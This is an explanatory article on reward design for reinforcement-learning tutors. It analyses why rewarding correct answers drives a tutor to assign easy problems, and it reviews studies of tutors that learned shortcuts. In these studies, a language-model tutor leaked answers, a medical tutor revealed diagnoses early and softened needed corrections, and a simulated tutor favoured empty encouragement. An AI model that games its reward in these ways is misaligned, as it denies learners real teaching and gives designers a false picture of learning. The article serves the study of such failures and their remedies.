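# Rewarding correct answers in intelligent tutoring systems: why the tutor assigns easy problems, and which rewards prevent it

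## Tutoring as a decision problem, and the case of the two skills

An intelligent tutoring system is a computer program that teaches by giving a student problems, checking the answers and adapting what comes next to what the student seems to know. In many of these programs, subject experts wrote the rules for adapting. Others learn their rules through reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and gradually shifts towards the actions that bring the highest total reward. Somebody has to decide what the reward measures. Correct answers are an obvious candidate because the program already records them. But a program rewarded for correct answers may earn the highest total by giving students problems they find easy, whether or not they learn anything from them.

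Emma Brunskill, a computer scientist at Stanford University, puts this problem to students in the first lecture of her reinforcement learning course, CS234. Her imaginary pupil knows neither addition, which is easier, nor subtraction, which is harder. The tutor, a computer program, can offer practice in either one, and it receives +1 for each problem the pupil gets right and −1 for each one the pupil gets wrong. Brunskill (2022), in *Lecture 1*, then asks, "Which items will agent learn to give to max expected reward?" She also asks whether this is the best way to optimize for learning and, if not, "what other reward might one give to encourage learning?" The slides give no answer. One slide has blank space after the words "State", "Actions", "Reward model" and "Meaning of dynamics model", and students get five minutes to write before discussing the problem in small groups.

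The earliest version found is in Brunskill (2019), *Lecture 1*, under the heading "Artificial Tutor". Her opening slides for *CS234* (2018) include the examples that come just before it in 2019 (web advertising, a robot unloading a dishwasher, blood pressure control) but not the tutor. She may have used the case aloud before 2019. In the final week of the course, Brunskill (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning and Reward*, reminded the class of the case and asked whether the system's human designer would likely want the behavior it learns. Brunskill (2026), in *Lecture 1*, set the case again in nearly the same words as in 2019.

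### What the tutor decides

A tutoring system makes decisions at two scales, which researchers call the outer loop and the inner loop. In the outer loop, it picks the next problem and decides when the student has practiced a skill enough to move on. In the inner loop, it decides what help to give within a problem: a hint, a worked version of the next step, or nothing, so that the student has to attempt the step alone. Brunskill's case has only a very small outer loop, in which the tutor repeatedly chooses between addition and subtraction.

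To apply reinforcement learning, a designer has to describe tutoring as a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of a sequence of choices made under uncertainty. The two-skill case is small enough to show every part of such a process.

The *state* is the information that determines what happens next. In a simple version, the state is whether the student knows addition and whether they know subtraction. That gives four possible states, and the student starts in the one where they know neither skill. A designer could also use a more detailed state, such as a proficiency score for each skill or the full history of questions and answers.

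An *action* is what the tutor does at each step, in this case giving an addition problem or a subtraction problem.

The *reward* is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for an incorrect one. If the student has probability p of answering correctly, the average reward is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. A problem the student has an 80% chance of getting right has an average reward of 0.6, and one with a 30% chance has an average reward of −0.4.

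The *dynamics model* gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and the action. For example, it includes the probability that a student who cannot subtract learns to do so from one subtraction problem. No other part of the description represents learning. The reward depends on the answer alone, so learning affects the tutor's total reward only by changing later answers.

A *policy* is the tutor's rule for choosing an action in each state. "Give addition until the student knows it, then give subtraction" is a policy, and so is "always give addition". A policy can also involve chance, for example by giving subtraction with probability one in five.

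Finally, the *discount factor*, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later reward counts against immediate reward. The tutor's training pushes it towards the policy with the highest expected value of

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward for the first problem, r₂ for the second, and so on. As Brunskill explains in the 2026 slides, a discount factor of 0 means that only the immediate reward matters, while a factor of 1 makes future reward as good as present reward. The latter is usable when lessons always have an end. Without an end the total could grow forever, and a factor below 1 prevents that: at γ = 0.9, an endless run of correct answers is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

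The choice of γ matters a good deal in this case. A student who cannot yet subtract will get most of the first subtraction problems wrong, and each wrong answer immediately takes a point off the tutor's total. The correct answers that this practice makes possible come later, so they count for less. At γ = 0.9, a correct answer ten problems from now adds only about 0.35 of a point to the total, and at γ = 0.5 it adds about a thousandth of a point.

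### Estimating what the student knows

The state includes "knows addition", but the tutor cannot observe whether that is true. It sees only the student's answers, and a student can get a problem right by guessing or get it wrong through carelessness despite knowing how to do it. A decision process with a hidden state is called a *partially observable* Markov decision process. Tutoring systems usually handle the hidden state with knowledge tracing, which estimates the probability that a student knows a skill from their past answers.

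Albert Corbett and John Anderson published the classic method, Bayesian knowledge tracing, in 1995. It treats each skill separately, and assumes that at any moment the student either knows the skill or does not. Each skill has four parameters:

- P(L₀), the probability that the student knows the skill before any practice;
- P(T), the probability that a student who does not know the skill learns it at a given practice opportunity;
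- P(G), the guess probability, which is the chance of a correct answer without the skill;
- P(S), the slip probability, which is the chance of a wrong answer with it.

Write P(L) for the current estimate that the student knows the skill. The predicted chance of a correct answer to the next problem is

P(correct) = P(L)(1 − P(S)) + (1 − P(L))P(G).

Once the answer is in, the tutor updates its estimate in two steps. The first applies Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. After a correct answer,

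P(L | correct) = P(L)(1 − P(S)) / [P(L)(1 − P(S)) + (1 − P(L))P(G)],

and after a wrong one,

P(L | wrong) = P(L)P(S) / [P(L)P(S) + (1 − P(L))(1 − P(G))].

The second step allows for the possibility that the student has just learned something from the problem:

new P(L) = P(L | answer) + (1 − P(L | answer))P(T).

Suppose the tutor starts with a 0.30 probability that the student knows addition, with P(T) = 0.10, P(G) = 0.20 and P(S) = 0.10. The predicted chance of a correct answer is 0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.41. If the student answers correctly, Bayes' rule gives 0.27/0.41, or about 0.66, and the learning step raises this to about 0.69. If the student answers wrongly, Bayes' rule gives 0.03/0.59, or about 0.05, and the learning step raises this to about 0.15. With these parameters, a single answer changes the estimate a lot, and two more correct answers would raise it from 0.69 to 0.92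 and then to 0.98.

Tutors that use this method commonly treat a skill as mastered once the estimate passes a threshold, often 0.95, and then move on to the next skill. In the example, passing the threshold takes three correct answers in a row. This rule is a policy, though one written by a designer rather than learned by a program. Bayesian knowledge tracing estimates the hidden state but includes no reward, so the designer still has to decide what the tutor should try to achieve with that estimate.

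The standard version also makes the simplifying assumptions that students never forget, that practicing addition has no effect on subtraction, and that a student is as likely to learn from a problem answered wrongly as from one answered correctly. It treats all problems on a skill as equally hard, which limits its usefulness for a tutor whose main decision is which problem to give.

### The difficulty of a problem

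The Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, deals with difficulty directly. It gives each student an ability θ and each problem a difficulty b, both on the same scale, and makes the chance of a correct answer depend only on the difference between them:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)).

When a student's ability equals a problem's difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is one half. Suppose a student has ability 0, an addition problem has difficulty −1, and a subtraction problem has difficulty +1. The student has about a 73% chance of getting the addition problem right and about a 27% chance on the subtraction problem. Under Brunskill's reward, the tutor receives an average of +0.46 for assigning the addition problem and −0.46 for the subtraction problem. If the student's ability rises to 1, the chances become 88% and 50%. Addition still gives the tutor a higher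 average reward, even though the student has improved at both skills.

The Rasch model describes a student's ability at one moment but not how it changes with practice, so a tutor that plans ahead also needs an assumption about how students learn.

The word "easier" in the exercise could mean more than one thing. In the Rasch model, an easier problem is one that the student is more likely to get right today. In Bayesian knowledge tracing, a student who definitely knows neither skill answers correctly only by guessing, so addition could be easier because it is easier to guess or because students learn it faster (a higher P(T)). The slides do not specify which. Faster learning makes no difference for a tutor that considers only the next answer, but it can matter a lot for one that looks further ahead.

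### How reinforcement learning came into tutoring

The idea of using decision processes to plan instruction is about as old as the theory itself. In 1960 Ronald Howard published *Dynamic Programming and Markov Decision Processes*, one of the founding texts of the field, and a two-page article suggesting that computers could tailor the order of instruction to each student. His doctoral student Richard Smallwood took up the idea in a 1962 dissertation on teaching machines, which probably contains the first test of such a policy on real students. Smallwood's student Edward Sondik credited the work on teaching with prompting his early and important treatment of decision processes with hidden states.

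The psychologist Richard Atkinson, also at Stanford, went furthest in this first period. In 1972 he argued that a theory of instruction needs a model of how students learn, a list of the teacher's possible actions, a statement of the objectives, and a scale for weighing the costs of actions against the value of reaching those objectives. These correspond closely to the parts of a decision process. He tested the approach on German vocabulary, with a model in which a word could be unlearned, temporarily learned or permanently learned. The reward was one point for each word permanently learned at the end, as measured by a delayed test. Finding the best policy for a whole course of study was too hard, so the program planned only one step ahead, choosing the word most likely to become permanently learned if it was presented next. Drilling a word the student had already permanently learned added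 nothing to the reward, even if the student always got it right.

Work on deriving optimal teaching policies nearly stopped from the mid-1970s until the early 2000s. It resumed once researchers could test the policies in intelligent tutoring systems and reinforcement learning had become its own field. Research increased again in the 2010s, as large online courses produced far more data and researchers began to combine reinforcement learning with deep neural networks. Results with students have been mixed but encouraging on balance. In somewhat more than half of the controlled studies up to 2018, the learned policy did better than the alternatives.

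Atkinson's reward was close to what a teacher wants, but it depended on a test given after the teaching ended. A tutor can check whether the student's answer is correct after every problem, so designers are tempted to use correct answers as a *proxy reward*, a measurable quantity rewarded in place of the learning itself. *Reward hacking* means raising the proxy in a way that does not serve the designer's aim.

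The slides leave the exercise open, but the class seems to have answered it aloud in at least one year. Recall's *Stanford CS234 Reinforcement Learning I Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) is a machine-made summary of a recorded lecture, so it is not a reliable guide to the exact words. According to the summary, the discussion concluded that the tutor might give only easy questions, keeping the student on addition and never teaching subtraction, and the lecture then introduced the term "reward hacking". The more specific name for assigning only problems the student is already likely to get right is collapse onto easy problems.

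## Why rewarding correct answers selects easy problems

A tutor rewarded for correct answers gains something from teaching, because a student who has learned a skill gets more problems right later. We can illustrate whether that gain is large enough to make the tutor assign harder problems by putting invented numbers on the two-skill case. The student starts out knowing neither addition nor subtraction. Each addition problem has a 0.3 chance of teaching addition, and each subtraction problem has a 0.1 chance of teaching subtraction. For both skills, the guess probability is 0.2 and the slip probability is 0.1.

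### A lesson of twenty problems

Knowledge tracing gives the chance of a correct answer at each point in the lesson. van de Sande (2013), in *Properties of the Bayesian Knowledge Tracing Model*, derived a formula for the average student. After j earlier problems on a skill,

P(correct) = 1 − P(S) − (1 − P(S) − P(G))(1 − P(L₀))(1 − P(T))^j.

The last factor, (1 − P(T))^j, is the chance that a student who did not know the skill at the start still does not know it after j problems. With the numbers above, the formula becomes 0.9 − 0.7(1 − P(T))^j. On the first problem, j = 0, so the student has a 20% chance of getting it right. With enough practice, the chance rises towards 90%.

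The average reward for a problem, 2p − 1 as before, is therefore 0.8 − 1.4(1 − P(T))^j. Adding this up over n problems on one skill gives

total reward = 0.8n − 1.4 × [1 − (1 − P(T))^n] / P(T).

For 20 addition problems, the total is 16 − 1.4 × 0.9992/0.3, or about 11.3. For 20 subtraction problems, it is 16 − 1.4 × 0.8784/0.1, or about 3.7. If the tutor gives ten of each, addition contributes about 3.5 and subtraction about −1.1, for a total of about 2.3. The expected number of skills the student knows at the end is the sum of the probabilities of having learned each one.

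| Plan for 20 problems | Expected reward | Expected skills known at the end |
|---|---|---|
| All addition | 11.3 | 1.0 |
| All subtraction | 3.7 | 0.9 |
| Ten of each | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Seven addition, thirteen subtraction | 1.3 | 1.7 |

Dividing 20 problems seven and thirteen between the two skills teaches more than any other split chosen in advance, yet it earns only about a ninth of the reward for assigning all addition. Even assigning all subtraction earns more than assigning ten of each, although it leaves the student with about half as much knowledge. When a tutor teaches both skills, the student goes through an early period of wrong answers on each one, which leaves fewer problems for correct answers.

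At the start of this lesson, the student has a 20% chance of answering either kind of problem correctly. Addition becomes easier only because the student learns it faster. By the end, there is a 99.9% chance that the student knows addition. Rewarding correct answers therefore does encourage the tutor to teach, but in this lesson it encourages teaching only one skill.

### Why no other policy does better

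The table compares only fixed plans, but a short proof shows that no policy can do better in this case than assigning only addition. That includes policies that respond to the student's answers, such as one that assigns addition until the student seems to know it and then switches.

The expected reward from a problem is −0.6 plus 1.4 times the probability that the student knows the skill it tests. The tutor therefore maximizes the expected reward on any given problem by maximizing that probability, which can be no higher than the probability that the student knows at least one of the two skills.

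Now consider a student who knows neither skill. The probability that the student still knows neither is 0.7 after one addition problem and 0.9 after one subtraction problem. So whatever the tutor assigns, the chance that the student still knows neither after n problems is at least 0.7^n, and the chance that the student knows at least one is at most 1 − 0.7^n. Assigning only addition reaches this limit, and the tutor then tests the same skill that the student may have learned. This policy therefore gives the highest possible expected reward on every problem in the lesson.

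A policy that is best on every problem is also best in total, so assigning only addition problems is optimal for every discount factor and lesson length. (At a discount factor of 0, only the first problem counts, and all policies tie.) Watching the answers does not help either. The tutor can use them to infer something about what the student knows, but they do not change the chance that the next problem teaches a new skill. Even a tutor that could observe the student's knowledge directly would face the same limit.

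The proof keeps the simplifying assumptions of knowledge tracing, including no forgetting and no transfer between skills. It also requires the two skills to have the same guess and slip probabilities. These must add up to less than 1, since otherwise, as van de Sande points out, learning a skill would not make correct answers more likely. The tutor must not run out of addition problems, and the student must know neither skill at the start. If the student might already know one of them, the tutor could gain by trying both and staying with whichever went better, though it would then be looking for a skill the student already has. If the student certainly knows addition, the tutor earns 0.8 per addition problem, the most that any problem can earn.

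*Tight Policy Regret Bounds for Improving and Decaying Bandits*, by Heidari, Kearns and Roth, gives a more general result that covers learning curves of other shapes. It studies a version of the multi-armed bandit, a problem in which a program repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. The motivating example is assigning tasks to workers who improve with practice. The paper proves that if every option's payoff rises each time the program chooses it, the best plan is to choose the same option every time.

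The same argument applies to tutoring. If a fixed plan includes both skills, and its last addition problem has at least as high an expected reward as its last subtraction problem, then replacing every subtraction problem with another addition problem cannot lower the total expected reward. Practice only raises the chance of success, so each new addition problem earns at least as much as the last original one, which earned at least as much as any of the subtraction problems. If the last subtraction problem has the higher expected reward, the same reasoning favors assigning only subtraction.

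This result is weaker than the proof for the two-skill case because it applies only to plans fixed in advance and to undiscounted totals. But it is also broader, since it assumes only that success rates rise with practice, not a particular model of learning. Rising success rates push the tutor towards a single skill, and which skill that is depends on which yields the most correct answers over the lesson, usually but not always the easier one.

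### How the student's learning feeds the collapse

In the two-skill case, the problem gets worse as the student improves at addition, because the tutor loses more reward by switching to subtraction. After five addition problems, the student has a 78% chance of getting the next one right, against 20% for a first subtraction problem, so switching would lower the tutor's expected reward on the next problem by about 1.16 points. After ten addition problems, the chance is 88% and the expected loss is 1.36 points.

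The tutor keeps losing points after the first subtraction problem. With a 0.1 chance of learning from each problem, a student needs ten problems on average to learn subtraction, and gets about eight of them wrong. A student who knew addition would have gotten about one wrong in ten addition problems. The tutor loses 14 points from the seven extra wrong answers, because each one replaces a +1 with a −1. Once the student has learned subtraction, they get 90% of problems right on either skill, so the tutor never earns those points back. The tutor loses the most by moving on when the student has mastered addition, which is when a mastery rule would have it move on.

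So far the tutor has known how students learn. In practice it often has to estimate success rates from the answers it sees, and this can make it settle on easy problems before it has learned much about the alternatives. The simplest method, called greedy, tries each option once and from then on chooses whichever has the highest average reward so far. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Jedor, Louëdec and Perchet, 2021) points out that when each attempt either succeeds or fails, a greedy program tends to return only to options that succeeded on the first try and to drop the others for good. In the paper's example, one option succeeds 90% of the time and the other 10%. The program fails to find the better option with a probability of at least 0.01, because that option can fail on its only trial while the worse one succeeds.

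The student in the earlier Rasch example has a 73% chance of solving an addition problem and a 27% chance of solving a subtraction problem. There is a 53% chance that the student gets the first addition problem right and the first subtraction problem wrong. Subtraction then has an average reward of −1. Addition's average always stays above −1 because it includes a success, so the tutor never assigns subtraction again. The tutor is far less likely to get stuck on subtraction, the harder skill, because that requires the opposite result, which has a probability of 7%.

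The lock-in matters more when students learn, because a single subtraction problem measures how well the student subtracts now, not how well they would after practice. Heidari and colleagues note that the greedy method fails for options that improve with use, since the best option may start with the lowest payoff.

Knowledge tracing does not remove the weakness if the tutor looks only one problem ahead. In the 20-problem lesson, both skills start with a 20% chance of a correct answer. If the tutor begins with subtraction, its estimate that the student knows subtraction rises to at least 0.1 after every answer, right or wrong, because the model allows for learning. The predicted chance of success is then at least 27% on subtraction but still 20% on addition, so the tutor gives subtraction for the rest of the lesson and earns 3.7 instead of 11.3.

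Designers can prevent this kind of lock-in by making the tutor explore, for example by sometimes picking a problem at random. Exploration corrects wrong estimates of success rates, but it does not change the reward, so a tutor with perfectly accurate estimates would still assign only addition in the two-skill case. A large set of problems may even speed up the collapse onto easy problems. Jedor and colleagues found that greedy choice does very well when there are many options and relatively little time, because it quickly finds one of the many nearly best options. For a tutor rewarded for correct answers, these are the problems that the student almost always gets right.

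### Students who quit after failing

In the lesson above, the student stays for all 20 problems. Real students can leave, and the tutor then receives no more rewards from them. If wrong answers make students more likely to leave, assigning a hard problem reduces the reward the tutor can expect from later problems as well as from that one.

Ben-Porat, Cohen and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Attrition in Recommender Systems with Departing Bandits*, analyzed this situation for websites that recommend articles. A user clicks on a recommendation with probability P. A user who clicks always stays for another one, and a user who does not click leaves with probability Λ. In the tutoring version, a correct answer takes the place of a click. The student then leaves after any given problem with probability Λ(1 − P), and so attempts 1/(Λ(1 − P)) problems on average. A share P of these are correct,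 which makes the expected number of correct answers

P / (Λ(1 − P)).

When all users are alike, the best policy is to keep choosing the option with the highest value of this expression.

Suppose that students leave after 10% of their wrong answers. If the tutor gives only problems with a 95% success rate, a student attempts 200 on average and gets 190 right. With problems at a 50% success rate, a student attempts 20 on average and gets 10 right. Without dropout, the easy problems would produce 1.9 times as many correct answers in the same number of attempts. With dropout, they produce 19 times as many. The easy and hard problems would produce the same number of correct answers only if students were 19 times as likely to leave after failing an easy problem as after failing a hard one. This calculation assumes that success rates stay fixed, so it leaves out learning.

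Brunskill's reward of −1 for a wrong answer means that problems with a success rate below 50% lose points on average. A tutor that had only such problems to give would therefore score higher if the student quit early.

There is good evidence that errors make students leave. Johansson (2024), in *Applications of Online Learning Systems*, reports that students leave about 30% of sessions early in Math Garden, an online program for practicing arithmetic, and that successive errors predict quitting. Students react differently to errors, and *Three Strikes and Who is Out?* (Johansson, Savi and colleagues, 2026) examines these differences using practice data from more than 200,000 primary-school students. Some students quit at the first problem of an assignment, and *Be back in 5 minutes* reports that many of them do so after learning that they got it wrong.

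However, fewer errors do not always keep students working. *Show me the numbers!* (2023) describes an experiment on a German spelling platform that compared the ordinary version with three adaptive ones. One adaptive version showed the spelling rule as a hint when the student's predicted chance of success was below 50%. Error rates fell in the adaptive groups, but dropout rose in all three. Suggested explanations include boredom and a feeling of having practiced enough, which can be a good reason to stop. The experiment changed the support students received as well as the difficulty of their problems, so it does not directly test the dropout argument. But it suggests that the model's assumption that students never leave after a success omits something important.

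### Would a far-sighted tutor invest in harder work?

In the two-skill case, the proof shows that no discount factor makes the tutor accept wrong answers now in exchange for a more capable student later. Short-sightedness therefore does not explain the collapse in that case. But the case allows no transfer between skills, so the explanation should also be checked under assumptions that favor it more.

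Suppose the student gets easy problems right 95% of the time and would get a particular hard problem right 50% of the time. Assigning the hard problem costs the tutor 0.45 of a correct answer on average. Afterwards, the student's success rate can rise from 95% to 100% at most, so each later problem can pay back no more than 0.05. The tutor needs at least 0.45/0.05 = 9 later problems to break even. (Using +1 and −1 doubles both the cost and the repayment, so the answer is the same.)

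Discounting makes the repayment smaller. With an endless series of later problems, the most the tutor can get back is

0.05 × (γ + γ² + γ³ + …) = 0.05γ/(1 − γ),

which reaches 0.45 only when γ is at least 0.9. At exactly 0.9 the tutor would need the series to go on forever. At 0.95 it needs 13 later problems, and at 0.99 it needs 10.

These are minimum requirements, because they assume that a single hard problem makes the student perfect from then on. If it takes five hard problems, each with a 50% success rate, the tutor needs 45 later problems to break even and a discount factor of at least 0.979. If one hard problem raises later success only from 95% to 96%, the tutor again needs 45 later problems, and a discount factor of at least 0.978. Long courses and high discount factors can meet these conditions, so the reply can be right in principle. But the tutor would also have to discover the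 benefit from data, and a one-percentage-point improvement spread over dozens of later answers is hard to detect.

A tutor that counts later correct answers as well as the current one may have good reason to give struggling students difficult but useful problems. Suppose a student gets 70% of easy problems right and 50% of hard ones. Assigning a hard problem instead of an easy one lowers the expected number of correct answers by 0.2. But what the student learns from it could in theory raise the expected number by up to 0.3 on each later problem, so one later problem could be enough to make up the loss. The tutor has less reason to keep assigning hard problems as the student's success rate approaches 100%, because the student has less room to improve.

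The limit on the reward is central to why the tutor selects easy problems. *A Theoretical Model for Grit in Pursuing Ambitious Ends* (Blum, Diana and colleagues, 2025) studies a choice between a stable option, which always pays 1 per step, and a "striving" option, which pays nothing for an unknown number of steps and then pays steadily more, without limit. If the payoff then rises by 1 per step and the person has 100 steps in total, striving earns more than the stable option even when the first 85 steps pay nothing.

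But a correct answer earns the same reward however much the student had to learn to produce it. Blum and colleagues note that if the striving option gave a fixed reward after the wait, always choosing the stable option would be good enough by one of their standards, which compares the reward a person gets with the best they could have gotten in hindsight. A tutor rewarded for correct answers is closer to this case, because it can get at most one point per problem, however skilled the student becomes.

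### When the collapse fails

If any of the assumptions behind the proof fails, the tutor may have a reason to assign something else. For example, students may get bored with easy problems and start making careless mistakes. Heidari and colleagues also considered options whose rewards fall with use, and proved that the best policy then is to choose the option with the highest current reward, switching when its reward drops below another's. *Rotting Bandits* (2017) likewise finds that the best policy uses different options when rewards decline, and one of its examples is workers who get bored with repetitive tasks.

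But boredom has to be fairly strong to make a tutor assign hard problems. If the success rate on an easy problem starts at 95% and falls by three percentage points with each repetition, it takes 15 repetitions to reach the 50% rate of the hard one. The tutor would also switch to any other easy skill before it reached the hard problem. And if interest recovers after a break, the tutor has a reason to return to the easy problem. In *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects* (2020), payoffs fall with repetition and recover with rest, so it can help to choose a weaker option while the best one recovers. A tutor might similarly assign subtraction while the student's interest in addition recovers. A more realistic student would probably improve with practice at first and get bored later, and Heidari and colleagues left open how to learn a good policy for that pattern.

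Transfer between skills can also prevent the collapse, but only in some directions. Suppose each subtraction problem had more than a 0.3 chance of teaching addition. Starting the lesson with subtraction would then earn more reward on average than assigning only addition, because the student would have the same 20% chance of answering the first problem correctly and would be more likely to know addition from the second problem onwards. Transfer in the other direction, where knowing addition helps the student learn subtraction, doesn't prevent the collapse. The chance of learning a first skill stays the same, so the limit in the proof still holds, and assigning only addition still reaches it. School subjects often have links of this second kind, where earlier skills help with later ones, but these links alone don't make the tutor move on to the later skills.

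The tutor may also prefer the harder skill if students eventually become more reliable at it. Suppose the slip probability for subtraction is 0.02 instead of 0.1, so that a student who knows subtraction gets 98% of problems right, compared with 90% for addition. Assigning only subtraction then earns more reward than assigning only addition in lessons of at least 69 problems, or in an endless lesson if the discount factor is above about 0.98. *Nearly-tight Approximation Guarantees for the Improving Multi-Armed Bandits Problem* (2024) gives an example of why a tutor might miss this advantage. Two options improve at the same rate for the first half of the available time, then one levels off and the other keeps rising. The one that keeps rising earns a third more over the whole period, but the two are indistinguishable before the halfway point. A tutor that found the advantage would still tend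 to concentrate on one skill, in this case the harder one.

Finally, the tutor may run out of easy problems. If it has only a few addition problems and cannot repeat them, it has to assign some subtraction, but the lesson may still be unbalanced. In the 20-problem case, a mixed plan has a higher expected reward than all subtraction only if it includes at least 13 addition problems. If the tutor has 12 or fewer, the fixed plan with the highest expected reward is 20 subtraction problems and no addition.

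## Where tutors have raised their scores without more learning

The two-skill case is a thought experiment. None of the studies below describes a tutor that teaches real students, is rewarded for their correct answers, and ends up assigning only problems they already find easy. Some involve a similar reward but a different behavior, and others involve a different reward. Most use simulated students, which are programs that stand in for learners. The closest match comes from tutors built on large language models, which could not choose the problems but made each one easy in another way.

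### Making a problem easy by giving the answer

A tutor that talks with the student about a problem can raise the success rate by giving the student the answer, even on a hard problem, so it does not need to pick an easy one.

In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) measured how often a tutor does this when its reward depends on the student's success. They trained a fairly small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, to tutor a second language model that played the student. The 10,000 training problems came from the BigMath collection of math problems, and the student could solve each one 1% to 60% of the time on its own. The tutor and student exchanged up to 16 messages about a problem. The student then attempted it several times, and the tutor's reward was the share of attempts that were correct.

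This reward is similar to Brunskill's because both depend on whether the student answers correctly. But here the tutor receives the reward once per conversation, gets no negative reward for wrong answers, and cannot choose the problem.

The training method helps explain why giving the answer spreads. For each problem, the program runs eight conversations, then makes the tutor's messages more likely if their conversation's reward was above the average of the eight, and less likely if it was below. Suppose the tutor gives away the answer in two of the conversations, and the student then succeeds every time, for a reward of 1. In the other six, the tutor guides the student without giving the answer, and the student succeeds 40% of the time, for a reward of 0.4. The average is 0.55, so training makes giving the answer more likely and guiding less likely. In the next round, more of the eight conversations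 will probably contain the answer.

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained a tutor by rewarding it only for the success of a student model. The tutor gave away the answer in 29.3% of test conversations before training and 89.5% after, as judged by another language model. Its score also rose, with the student model's success rate improving by 36.2 percentage points over a conversation, compared with 11.3 points before the tutor's training. But the student model could see the whole conversation when it made its final attempts, so it could copy the answer. Because the study compared the same tutor before and after training, there is good evidence that the reward caused the change.

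Their remedy was to subtract a penalty, written λ, from the reward. During training, a language model checks each conversation for leaked answers and for helpfulness, and the tutor pays the penalty if the conversation fails any check:

reward = share of correct final attempts − λ (if the conversation fails a check).

If a student who has seen the answer always succeeds and the checks catch every leak, the tutor earns 1 − λ for giving the answer, where λ is the penalty for a leak. Guiding the student instead earns p on average, where p is the student's probability of success with guidance alone. Giving the answer therefore earns more only when p is below 1 − λ. With a penalty of 0.5, that means problems the student has less than a 50% chance of solving with guidance. At 0.75 the limit falls to 25%, and at 1 or above giving the answer never earns more.

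| Tutor | Improvement in success rate (percentage points) | Conversations that leaked the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| No penalty | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| Penalty of 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| Penalty of 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| Penalty of 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| Penalty of 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| Penalty of 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

Most of the reduction in leaks came from the first half-point of penalty. After that, the results were uneven, and the tutor leaked more answers at penalties of 1.0 and 1.25 than at 0.75. According to the calculation, it should have stopped completely at 1.0. It may have continued because the checks missed some leaks. If they caught only half, a penalty of 1.5 would reduce the tutor's reward by 0.75 on average, and giving the answer would again earn more than guidance on problems where guidance succeeds less than 25% of the time. Some leaks are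 also harder to recognize than others. Tutors with low penalties sometimes gave fragments of the answer, for example by asking the student to complete a simple sum, even though their instructions prohibited this.

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues describe the results as a trade-off between student success and good teaching, but some of the success came from copying when there was no penalty. The lower figures further down the table therefore do not necessarily mean that students would learn less. The experiment did not measure learning. The paper acknowledges that measuring it would take a later test on related problems, and that no real students took part.

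Preventing answer leaks is not enough to make a tutor useful. In one variant, the researchers removed the reward for the student's success and kept only the one for passing the checks. The tutor leaked the answer in 3.4% of conversations, but the student's success rate improved by only 7.6 points, less than with the untrained tutor.

A tutor can also leak answers without having been trained on a badly chosen tutoring reward. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model that the researchers instructed to tutor but did not train to do so, gave away the answer in 35.2% of conversations. The evidence of reward hacking is the rise in the leak rate from 29.3% to 89.5% when the tutor was trained on student success.

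He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ClinTutor-R1*, saw the same shortcut in a tutor that asks groups of medical trainees questions to help them work out a patient's diagnosis together. In early experiments with simulated trainees, the reward emphasized whether the group eventually reached the correct diagnosis, and the tutor learned to reveal it early. The researchers then changed the reward to score the quality of the questioning separately from the outcome. They do not report how often the early versions revealed the diagnosis, so this case confirms that the shortcut can appear in another subject but not how common it is. Their later test with 200 medical students used the finished tutor, so it does not show how the shortcut would have affected real learners.

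He and colleagues found a second problem in these experiments. When the reward emphasized friendliness, the tutor sometimes softened or avoided corrections after a student suggested something medically dangerous. It raised its score by keeping the conversation pleasant, whether or not the student reached the right answer.

### Encouragement that teaches nothing

*Pedagogical Safety in Educational Reinforcement Learning* (Olukola and Rahimi, 2026) simulates a similar problem in more detail. The tutor teaches 27 Python programming concepts to simulated students who are struggling, average or advanced. At each step it chooses one of eight actions, such as encouraging the student, giving a hint or assigning an exercise. It learns to predict which action will bring the highest immediate reward and does not plan further ahead.

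The researchers ran 120 sessions of 150 interactions each (18,000 in total), divided equally among four versions of the tutor. Three versions differ only in their reward, and the fourth also restricts which actions the tutor can choose. The first version is rewarded for engagement, the second for gains in mastery, and the third for a weighted mix of engagement (30%), mastery (50%) and whether the action suits the student's situation (20%).

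In this simulation, encouragement adds nothing to the student's knowledge but raises engagement more than any other action. The table gives the percentage of interactions in which each of the three unrestricted tutors chose each kind of action.

| Action | Engagement reward | Mastery reward | Mixed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouragement | 25.8 | 1.9 | 32.6 |
| Hints | 26.8 | 7.5 | 6.2 |
| Explanations | 19.9 | 67.5 | 18.7 |
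| Examples | 20.6 | 11.0 | 30.0 |
| Checks of knowledge | 2.6 | 2.7 | 5.0 |
| Exercises and challenges | 4.4 | 9.4 | 7.6 |

A tutor that picked among the eight actions at random would choose encouragement 12.5% of the time. The tutor with the engagement reward chose it about twice as often and rarely assigned exercises or challenges, which demand the most from students. More surprisingly, the tutor with the mixed reward chose encouragement even more often, although mastery had the largest weight in its reward.

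A 50% weight on mastery does not give it half the influence over what the tutor does, because the parts of the reward have different scales. Before applying the weights, the program multiplies each change in engagement by 3 and each change in mastery by 100. Encouragement raises engagement by as much as 0.8, so it can add 0.3 × 3 × 0.8 = 0.72 to the mixed reward. A teaching action raises mastery by roughly 0.01, which adds 0.5 × 100 × 0.01 = 0.5. Leaving aside the third part of the reward, the teaching action would also have to raise engagement by about 0.24 to match the 0.72 from encouragement.

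Olukola and Rahimi similarly suggest that a tutor chooses encouragement for its dependable reward when the gain from teaching is small or uncertain. (They put encouragement's contribution at 0.24, which leaves out the multiplication by 3.) This explains why a tutor with a mixed reward would keep choosing encouragement, but not why it would do so more often than a tutor rewarded only for engagement.

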